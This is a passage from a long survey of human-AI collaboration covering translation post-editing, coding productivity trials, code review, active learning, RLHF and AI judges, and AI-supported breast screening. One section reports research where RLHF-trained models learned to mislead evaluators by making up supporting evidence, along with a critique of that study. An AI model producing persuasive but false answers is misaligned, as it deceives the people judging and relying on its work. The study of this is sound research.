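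Green, Heer and Manning (2013) ran a more careful comparison in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*. They hired 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German, to translate 27 English sentences from Wikipedia. Each translator did some sentences unaided and the rest with a Google Translate draft, which they could edit or delete. Online raters then compared the translations in pairs without being told to favour either method.

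Post-editing was faster on average in all three languages, and the raters also preferred the results, though the difference in quality was smallest for German. Individual translators varied a lot, and six of the 16 German translators were faster without the drafts. When translators had a draft, they typed less and paused less often but for longer, and their final text was closer to the machine's wording than unaided translations were.

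Lin preferred to have the translator write and the software make suggestions. A second experiment, reported in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation* (Green, Wang and colleagues, 2014), compared this with post-editing. Unlike her other examples, it used the same translators and the same machine for both. In the interactive version, the system showed its translation in grey, updated the rest of the sentence to fit as the translator typed, and offered a menu of up to four ways to continue. In the post-editing version, the translator got the machine's best draft in a text box.

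| | Post-editing, seconds per sentence | Interactive, seconds per sentence | Better quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 46.0 | 54.6 | Interactive |
| English to German | 51.8 | 63.3 | No clear difference |

At these speeds, 150 French sentences would take just under two hours to post-edit and about 22 minutes longer to translate interactively. The gain in quality was modest. An interactive English translation had an estimated 53% chance of being judged better than a post-edited one. All the translators had post-edited before and none had used the interactive system, so practice might narrow the gap in speed. Still, the results only partly support Lin's preference. A publisher might pay for the extra time, but a company translating thousands of product descriptions probably wouldn't.

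Translations that departed further from the machine's draft were worse from French to English, where the machine was good, but better from English to German, where it was poor. This fits the laboratory finding that overruling a machine improves the result when the person is better at the task than the machine.

### What stays in the text

Raters who compare single sentences can miss changes that show up only across a whole text. Antonio Toral looked for such changes in *Post-editese* (2019), using three collections of translations in five translation directions. The post-edited texts were simpler in vocabulary, more uniform, and closer to the structure of the source language than human translations from scratch. An editor can correct every error in a draft and still leave most of the machine's wording in place, because a dull but correct word gives no reason to change it.

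### What translators think

Earlier surveys found that many translators strongly disliked working from machine drafts. The translators in the 2013 experiment were more favourable. Among them, 69% thought post-editing was the faster method, and 56% found the drafts useful, while 15% did not. The drafts came from Google Translate, but one translator wrote that they were "far better than the ones of Google", so some of the dislike evidently came from experience with older systems.

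Translators also have a grievance about pay. In an early 2024 survey of its members by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to reply. A translator can find a draft useful and still resent a client who pays less for correcting it, and a study that measures only speed and quality will miss that resentment.

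### Translation with large language models

Large language models let users make some corrections by giving instructions instead of editing the text themselves. Professional translators normally work from a brief, which describes the purpose of the text and its readers. Older translation software could make little use of one, but a user can now tell a chatbot that a leaflet is for anxious parents, supply a list of approved terms, and ask for a second version if the first is too formal.

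The drafts also read more smoothly, which makes some errors harder to notice. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, report that clumsy phrasing lowers readers' trust more than a wrong meaning does, although the wrong meaning is more likely to mislead them. Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025), in *Translation in the Hands of Many*, warn that the confident tone of language models makes this worse. Professionals probably now spend less time fixing sentences and more time comparing them with the original, so the timings from 2013 and 2014 are a poor guide to the work today.

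Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.03% of people who use machine translation are professional translators. In a survey of 2,520 public service workers in the UK, a third had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care, and few had any training in it. Someone who doesn't know the target language can't post-edit, so a common substitute is to translate the result back into the original language and see whether it still makes sense. In one experiment, this made people more confident in the translation but did not improve it.

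Savoldi and colleagues describe this as a shift from machine output that a professional revises to output that the public reads directly, and cite evidence that demand for translators has fallen as a result. In many of these uses, a person is still in the loop in that someone decides to send the message, but that person cannot tell whether the translation is right.

### Suggested replies and customer support

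Google's Smart Reply, which Anjuli Kannan and colleagues described in a 2016 paper of that name, offered three short answers to an email. People used it for about 10% of the replies they sent from Google's Inbox app on phones. The designers wanted the three answers to differ in meaning so that users had a real choice. If the most likely answers were all positive, the system replaced the third with a negative one.

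In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company. During chats with customers, an AI tool suggested replies that only the agent could see, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet.

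Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved the most, in both speed and quality. An earlier version of the paper estimated a 34% gain for this group and a 14% gain on average. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

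The tool's training probably explains much of this pattern. Its developers trained it on past conversations and had it favour the habits of the company's best agents. New agents therefore got advice that would normally take months to pick up, while top agents had to read extra suggestions that mostly repeated what they already knew. The study is good evidence of augmentation, but it can't show complementarity, because the company never let the tool answer customers alone.

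In an experiment published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals tasks such as writing a press release or a short report. Access to ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40% and raised graders' quality scores by 18%, with weaker writers gaining more. Most of those who used it reported submitting its first answer unedited, and the higher scores suggest that this was a reasonable choice for such short tasks.

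### Similar texts and borrowed opinions

A writer who accepts a suggestion saves time but also adopts the suggested phrasing, and perhaps an opinion that comes with it. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Kenneth Arnold, Krysta Chauncey and Krzysztof Gajos found that people wrote shorter photo captions when word suggestions were on the screen, and used fewer words that the system had not predicted.

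In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He asked people to write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback to be more helpful. InstructGPT made different people's essays more alike, but GPT-3 did not. The similarity came from the text that InstructGPT contributed, as the sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied.

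The 2025 meta-analysis on creativity found that people's ideas were somewhat more creative with generative AI but much less diverse (g = −0.86). Individual writers can't notice this loss of variety because it appears only when someone compares many texts. Teachers and editors, who read many people's work, are more likely to see it.

AI suggestions can also pull writers towards one culture's habits. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people from India and the United States write about topics such as their favourite food and festival, with or without AI suggestions. They report that the suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. The Indian participants also gained less speed than the Americans, partly because they had to correct more of what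 they accepted.

Writing with an AI assistant can also shift people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their stated opinions in a survey afterwards leaned the same way. This happened even though participants could reject every suggestion. People can check a sentence for mistakes without asking whether they would have made the argument at all. The survey came straight after the writing, so the experiment does not show how long the shift lasts.

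Suggested replies also affect the people who receive them. Jess Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people hold conversations in which some could use suggested replies. The suggestions sped up the conversations and made the language more positive, and people felt closer to partners who used more of them. However, people rated a partner worse if they suspected that partner of using suggestions.

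### Measured and felt speed in programming

The best evidence on whether people can tell how much AI helps them comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR paid them $150 an hour.

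Allowing the programmers to use AI made the tasks take 19% longer. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

Screen recordings show that the programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information when they used AI, but some of their time went to writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. They complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how the project worked. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time.

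The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). In this trial, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges that run from a clear saving to 9% more time.

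METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Lower pay, at $50 an hour, may also have put people off. Time had also become harder to measure, since a programmer might work on something else while an agent ran.

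The first trial's estimate of speed is therefore out of date, but METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown itself. Programmers may have overestimated their speed because AI made the work easier without making it faster. Some of them said that using it took less effort, and people may well remember easy work as having taken less time.

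People's estimates of their own speedup have since grown. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Unlike the programmers, the translators in 2013 were broadly right about which method was faster. Their task was short and repetitive, and they tried both methods one after the other, which may have made the difference easier to notice.

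### Who reads the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a better measure of gains over a longer period. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are packages of proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product.

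The company reached its target after ten months. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own adoption and use of AI. They could not tell how much of the rest was due to AI, because it arrived for everyone at once. The gain was similar for junior and senior engineers, unlike in customer support. It was much smaller in older code, which fits METR's first trial. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so most others would probably gain less.

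The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from first human review to acceptance. The company's target was based on the number of accepted changes, which reflected the extra code but not the extra reading.

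It's less clear whether quality suffered. Developers at this company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects. Data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, look worse. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, the 22,000 developers Faros tracked kept their individual gains, but review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than those gains.

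Reviewers elsewhere report the same pressure. In a survey described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. The largest survey is by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, who questioned 2,590 developers at a multinational software company in July and August. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Many thought that it had changed since AI began writing code:

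| Change since AI-assisted coding | Agree | Say the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to keep up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| Authors can't explain their changes more often | 49% | 26% |
| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |

The main difference from translation is that a programmer can pass on a draft without reading it, whereas a translator who post-edits a draft reads it before the client does. The reviewer then has to read and judge the code for both of them. One developer described asking colleagues about their code and hearing that "AI just did this and I left it like that." Reviewers also used to read less closely when they trusted the author, but an author's record is less informative when the reviewer doesn't know how much of the change that person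 wrote or read.

Seventy-one per cent of respondents said their reviews now focused more on higher-level questions such as design and intent, partly because automated tools catch small mistakes first. Most also believed that using AI to review code had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't. This could be because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to use AI. Still, given the results of METR's trial, reports of feeling faster need an independent check.

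Developers found it more useful when their organisation allowed enough time for review and moved some of the checking back to the code's author. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors work through an automated review before asking a colleague to look at a change. Authors then do some of the reading themselves, which gives them a reason to ask the AI for a smaller draft.

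## How human corrections are used to train the machine

A person's correction to a machine's draft can also serve as training data. In Lin's example, when Amazon's Alexa can't understand a request, the recording goes to a worker who types out what the customer said, and the transcript becomes training data for the speech recogniser.

Suppose a customer asks for a fifteen-minute timer and the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". A worker listens to the recording and types "fifteen". The company stores the recording with the corrected transcript, and once it has enough of these pairs, engineers adjust the model so that it gives the correct words a higher probability. They test the new version on recordings they kept out of the training and release it if it makes fewer mistakes than the old one. Workers then correct the recordings it still gets wrong.

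Workers may also start from the machine's draft. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that this can halve the time a transcript takes, with similar quality. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that correcting a draft is more efficient than typing everything when the draft's error rate is below 30%.

### Active learning

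No company can pay people to transcribe every recording. In active learning, the program selects the examples that people should label. The simplest method is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples the model is least sure about. Here are four invented recordings with the model's two likeliest readings of each:

| Recording | Likeliest reading | Second likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| A | "stop" (0.97) | "shop" (0.02) |
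| B | "fifteen" (0.51) | "fifty" (0.48) |
| C | "play Adele" (0.40) | "play a deal" (0.15) |
| D | "call Mum" (0.80) | "call Tom" (0.15) |

If the company can get only one label, a program that looks for the lowest top probability picks C, and one that looks for the smallest gap between the two readings picks B. B is probably the better choice, because customers will say "fifteen" again and C may be a mumble that the worker can't make out either.

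Choosing carefully which examples people label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose an insurer has 1,023 repair bills in order of size and wants to find the amount above which a handler always asks for a second quote. Asking about the middle bill of those still in doubt halves the possible cut-offs each time, so ten questions are enough. Someone who picked bills at random would need hundreds of answers to find the cut-off as exactly. The reduction is smaller in practice, because real problems involve more than one quantity and people don't answer consistently.

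People also dislike answering a long series of questions. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which people taught a robot new concepts. The robot learned faster when its program chose the examples, but the teachers found the constant questions annoying. Some lost track of what they were teaching or said they had begun to "turn their brain off".

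### Interactive machine learning

Amershi and colleagues argue for giving ordinary users more control over training. Traditionally, an expert meets the engineers, criticises the model's results and waits for a new version. In interactive machine learning, the model changes slightly after each correction, and the user sees the effect at once. In one early system, Crayons, a user brushes over parts of a photograph to mark a hand and its background. The program then divides the whole picture into hand and background, and the user adds strokes where it went wrong, usually along the edges of the hand. The user, rather than the program, finds the informative examples, and can pick out mistakes that the model is confident about.

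Users may also learn from training the machine. A professional cellist who was training a program to recognise bowing gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought.

Users don't always give the feedback an algorithm assumes. When people train a simulated animal with rewards and punishments, they give more rewards than punishments. Suppose a trainer gives a simulated frog an average of 1 point per step, and 10 points for reaching water, which ends the lesson. A frog that wanders for 30 steps earns 30 points, so an algorithm that maximises the total will keep the frog away from the water. Researchers saw this kind of failure in experiments and designed an algorithm that avoids it. In another experiment, users rewarded objects they wanted the program to pick up next, although the instructions said rewards were for past actions. The program learned better after the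 researchers changed it to treat these rewards as guidance.

### Snorkel and noisy rules

Lin complained that labels are a crude way to tell a machine what one wants. With Snorkel, an expert writes rules that label thousands of examples at once. A rule can be wrong, and it can leave an example unlabeled. Snorkel's introductory tutorial uses ten rules to find spam among YouTube comments. One rule labels a comment "spam" if it contains a web link, another if it contains "check" followed later by "out". A third labels a comment "not spam" if it has fewer than five words.

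Rules often disagree, so Snorkel estimates how accurate each one is and gives the better ones more weight. It can do this without knowing any right answers, by looking at how often the rules agree. A simplified case with three rules shows how. Assume that half of the comments are spam, that every rule always votes and does better than chance, that each is equally accurate on spam and other comments, and that they make mistakes independently. If rules 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂, then

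2 × (share of comments on which they agree) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Three rules make three pairs, whose agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If rule 1 agrees with each of the others on 66% of comments, and the others agree with each other on 58%, then solving the equations gives an accuracy of 90% for rule 1 and 70% for each of the others. When rule 1 votes "spam" and the other two vote "not spam", a majority vote labels the comment "not spam", but weighting the votes by accuracy gives a 62% probability that it is spam.

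Snorkel then trains an ordinary classifier on these labels. In the tutorial, a majority vote of the rules was right on 84.0% of test comments, the weighted vote on 86.0% and the classifier on 94.4%. The classifier can learn from words that no rule mentions but that often appear with words in the rules. The tutorial calls this a toy dataset, but *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) reports encouraging results on harder material. In its user study, experts built models 2.8 times as fast with Snorkel, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than models built from seven hours of hand labelling.

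The method can fail badly when some rules duplicate others. Ratner and colleagues give the example of five rules that always give the same label as each other and are right half the time, alongside five independent rules that are right 99% of the time. If a program treats all ten as independent, it will rate the five duplicates as perfect and the five good rules as no better than chance. Snorkel therefore checks for dependencies between rules and adjusts its estimates for them.

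### Learning from preferences

Nobody can write a rule for a good letter of condolence, but most people can say which of two letters they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a model. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) credits InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, with establishing the usual three steps:

1. Engineers train a language model to imitate good example answers.
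2. The model produces pairs of answers, people choose the better one in each pair, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices.
3. Engineers adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

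P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.9, the formula predicts that people will choose A 75% of the time. Training changes the scores so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use the separate reward model. It scores an answer as β × log(π / π_ref), where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a constant. These scores go into the same formula. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, and β is 0.5, the formula gives a 67% probability that a person would choose the preferred answer.

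A correction also shows a preference, since the editor presumably thinks the new version is better. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) uses this idea by having people mark particular passages in an answer and pairing each revision with the version before it. Because the two versions differ only slightly, comparing them shows more precisely what was wrong. On a small model, this worked better than existing methods.

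### Labels only for doubtful cases

At the insurer described earlier, handlers see only claims on which the model's confidence is below 0.97. Suppose the model gives a new kind of forged bill a confidence of 0.99. The insurer pays without a handler seeing the claim, so the log contains no correction to learn from. Retraining then improves the model on doubtful claims but not on these forgeries. Uncertainty sampling has the same weakness.

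Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines whether its outcome can be known. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of fraud detection, where a company can find out that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approved the purchase. Courts and child welfare agencies also don't know what would have happened if they had decided differently. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on known outcomes has to extrapolate to the other cases. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) warns that if the system that routes cases to people starts out biased, retraining on the resulting labels can pass the bias on.

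Reviewing a random sample of automatically paid claims can help an insurer detect forgeries. If 1% of 10,000 such claims are forged, and each forgery costs $400, the insurer loses $40,000. Reviewing a random 200 of the claims at $12 each costs $2,400 and has an 87% chance of including at least one forgery. A sample of 200 is too small to measure the forgery rate well, but finding even one forgery is enough to show that there is a problem.

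### Editors who keep the draft's mistakes

An editor who starts from a machine's draft tends to stay close to it, so some of the machine's errors end up in its training data. In a test described in *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021), a speech recogniser got 27% of characters wrong, and 17% were still wrong after editing. Some of the remaining errors may have come from the editor mishearing the speech rather than from the draft, because he was a trained but non-native speaker of the language.

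Better evidence comes from studies of people sorting text into categories. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers labelled quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Workers who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. The model's measured performance rose significantly when it was scored against these labels. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts also moved towards a model's labels. Their agreement with the model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

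These tasks often have several reasonable answers, so the change doesn't prove that the labels got worse, but it does make them a poor test of the model. The students in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) still corrected many of the suggestions they saw. A company can use quick, assisted labels for training if it keeps a separate test set labeled by people who never saw the machine's answers.

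### Labellers who disagree

In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the paper's authors compared the same pairs of AI answers. They agreed on 80% of 50 pairs when judging helpfulness but on only 60% when judging summaries, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

Preference training turns such disagreement into a small difference in scores. If 60% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference is the same whether all the labellers find the answers nearly equal or 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. In the second case, a model that always gives the higher-scoring answer will regularly disappoint a large minority, and nobody can detect this from the reward model.

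### Training on approval

Labellers can also agree on a wrong answer. If training rewards whatever people approve of, a model may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, which evaluators had ten minutes to test.

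The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a general reward model, based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots, or one made for the task. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose and evaluators made more mistakes:

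| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training with the general reward and 70.2% afterwards. The model had learned to make up supporting evidence, among other things.

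The result became less convincing when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

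The researchers repeated the training with the general reward, the full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two versions, although they found that many prompts in the programming task had also been cut off.

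The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how much normal training misleads people. They still show that a model can mislead people if its training rewarded plausible arguments. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real, and say it has caused trouble in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Their experiment suggests a partial remedy, which is to give whoever judges the answers the evidence needed to check them.

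### Feedback from AI

Much of the judging no longer involves people. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution or run the code. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a method in which an AI judge scores an answer against a rubric (a list of explicit criteria). AI can also replace people in choosing between two answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), an AI made these choices using written principles, and a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback gave results comparable to those from human feedback.

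The main attraction of synthetic comparisons is their low cost. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30, while generating and judging a synthetic one costs about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. They trained three small models on each kind of data. At equal cost, human data never did better than synthetic data. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

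Two features of the experiment favour the synthetic data. An AI judge decided which model's answers were better, although it agreed with each of the two human labellers about as often as they agreed with each other. The human and synthetic datasets also contained different conversations and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who did the judging. The most expensive human data came closest to the synthetic data or beat it, which suggests that human judgments are still useful to developers who can afford enough of them.

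AI judges have biases, including anchoring, which also affects human editors. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave AI judges a wrong earlier label along with the text. The label prevented 48% of the corrections the judges would otherwise have made, and changed about 10% of their right judgments to the wrong label.

In this research, people now mostly judge small samples, which show how far to trust the AI's judgments. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, mixing human examples with synthetic ones usually did worse than using the better of the two alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) got better results than a simple mixture by using a smaller set of human labels to correct for the AI's bias. Experts also supply preferences and rubric scores in fields where nobody can check answers automatically,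 as in *JudgmentBench* (2026).

Some of the human samples used to check AI judges are very small. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used three ordinary users as a "sanity check" on its AI judges. Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge on 50 comparisons per task. If a judge agrees with a person on 76% of 50 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between about 64% and 88%. A check of this size would catch a very bad judge but could miss a mediocre one.

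## Trials and reader studies in medicine

Medicine has the strongest field evidence on human-in-the-loop systems, mainly because somebody usually finds out whether a diagnosis was right. If a radiologist calls a woman back after a breast scan, further tests show whether she has cancer. If the radiologist wrongly sends her home, doctors will usually find the tumour later, and a cancer registry will record it. Few insurers learn as much about the claims they wrongly refuse. Hospitals are also used to running randomised trials, so researchers can test a way of reading scans much as they would test a drug.

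Trials in clinics follow real patients. Reader studies give doctors old scans or written cases with known answers, so they resemble the laboratory experiments described earlier, except that the participants are professionals. AI clearly helped in the largest screening trial, but doctors in several reader studies ignored good advice or followed bad advice.

### Before, during or after the doctor's reading

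Most European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Software can join in at three points:

| When the machine works | What it does | What it asks of the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Scores each scan and determines how many doctors read it | Stay alert on scans with low scores |
| During | Marks suspicious spots or suggests a diagnosis | Weigh the suggestion against their own reading |
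| After | Raises an alert if it disagrees with the doctor | Reopen a finished case and decide again |

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies with about a million mammograms. When software sorted the scans first, screening found as many cancers as standard reading, with 11% fewer recalls (women called back for more tests) and 44–70% fewer initial readings. When software replaced one of the two radiologists, detection also did not fall, but the effect on recalls varied because somebody still had to settle disagreements. Marks shown during reading may have raised detection, but only two studies tested them, and the plausible range was from 10% fewer cancers found to 91% more.

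Most of these studies were simulations on old mammograms, and they assumed that radiologists would read the same way with the software as without it. They also have the selective labels problem, because researchers often can't tell whether the software was right to flag a woman whom nobody called back for further tests.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women who attended screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. After each scan, a computer randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.

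In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and was designed to give each score to roughly a tenth of scans. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the scan before turning on the marks. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the flag was an obvious mistake. The radiologists made every final decision and could refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting of two colleagues.

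An earlier safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how well the score sorted the scans:

| Risk score | Scans | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

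Three-quarters of the scans scored 1 to 7, but these included only 6 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists found one cancer for about every 5,000 of these scans they read, compared with one for every 14 scans that scored 10. A second reading is therefore more useful for scans with high scores.

These are the results for the whole trial, with the later cancers from the two-year follow-up:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
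|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer found) | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, almost entirely because only 7% of the women in the AI group scored 10 and needed a second reader. Nobody measured the time saved, but at the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours.

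AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers, with a plausible range of 9% to 51%, and almost the same number of false positives. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never do, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Both groups had three cases of the least aggressive grade of the main in situ type.

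The radiologists helped by rejecting many of the program's flags. In the safety analysis, the program put 490 women in its top 1%. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 women, most of them probably healthy, and could have increased false positives in the AI group by nearly half.

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score to influence their decisions. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and a high score to make them look more closely. The steady false-positive rate suggests that this did no obvious harm, although the researchers warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software over time.

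### Cancers that appear between screenings

The trial mainly measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and some are tumours the radiologist missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

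Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. It passed, because the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported as "fewer missed cancer cases", but chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cancers. The result is better evidence that a programme can cut reading by 44% without missing many more cancers.

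Gommers and colleagues also report higher sensitivity, which is the share of all known cancers that screening caught. In the AI group, screening caught 338 cancers and 82 were found afterwards, a sensitivity of 80.5%. With standard reading, it caught 262 and 93 were found afterwards, a sensitivity of 73.8%. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some are probably early finds that would have grown, and others might never have caused harm. If most are early finds, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screenings. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

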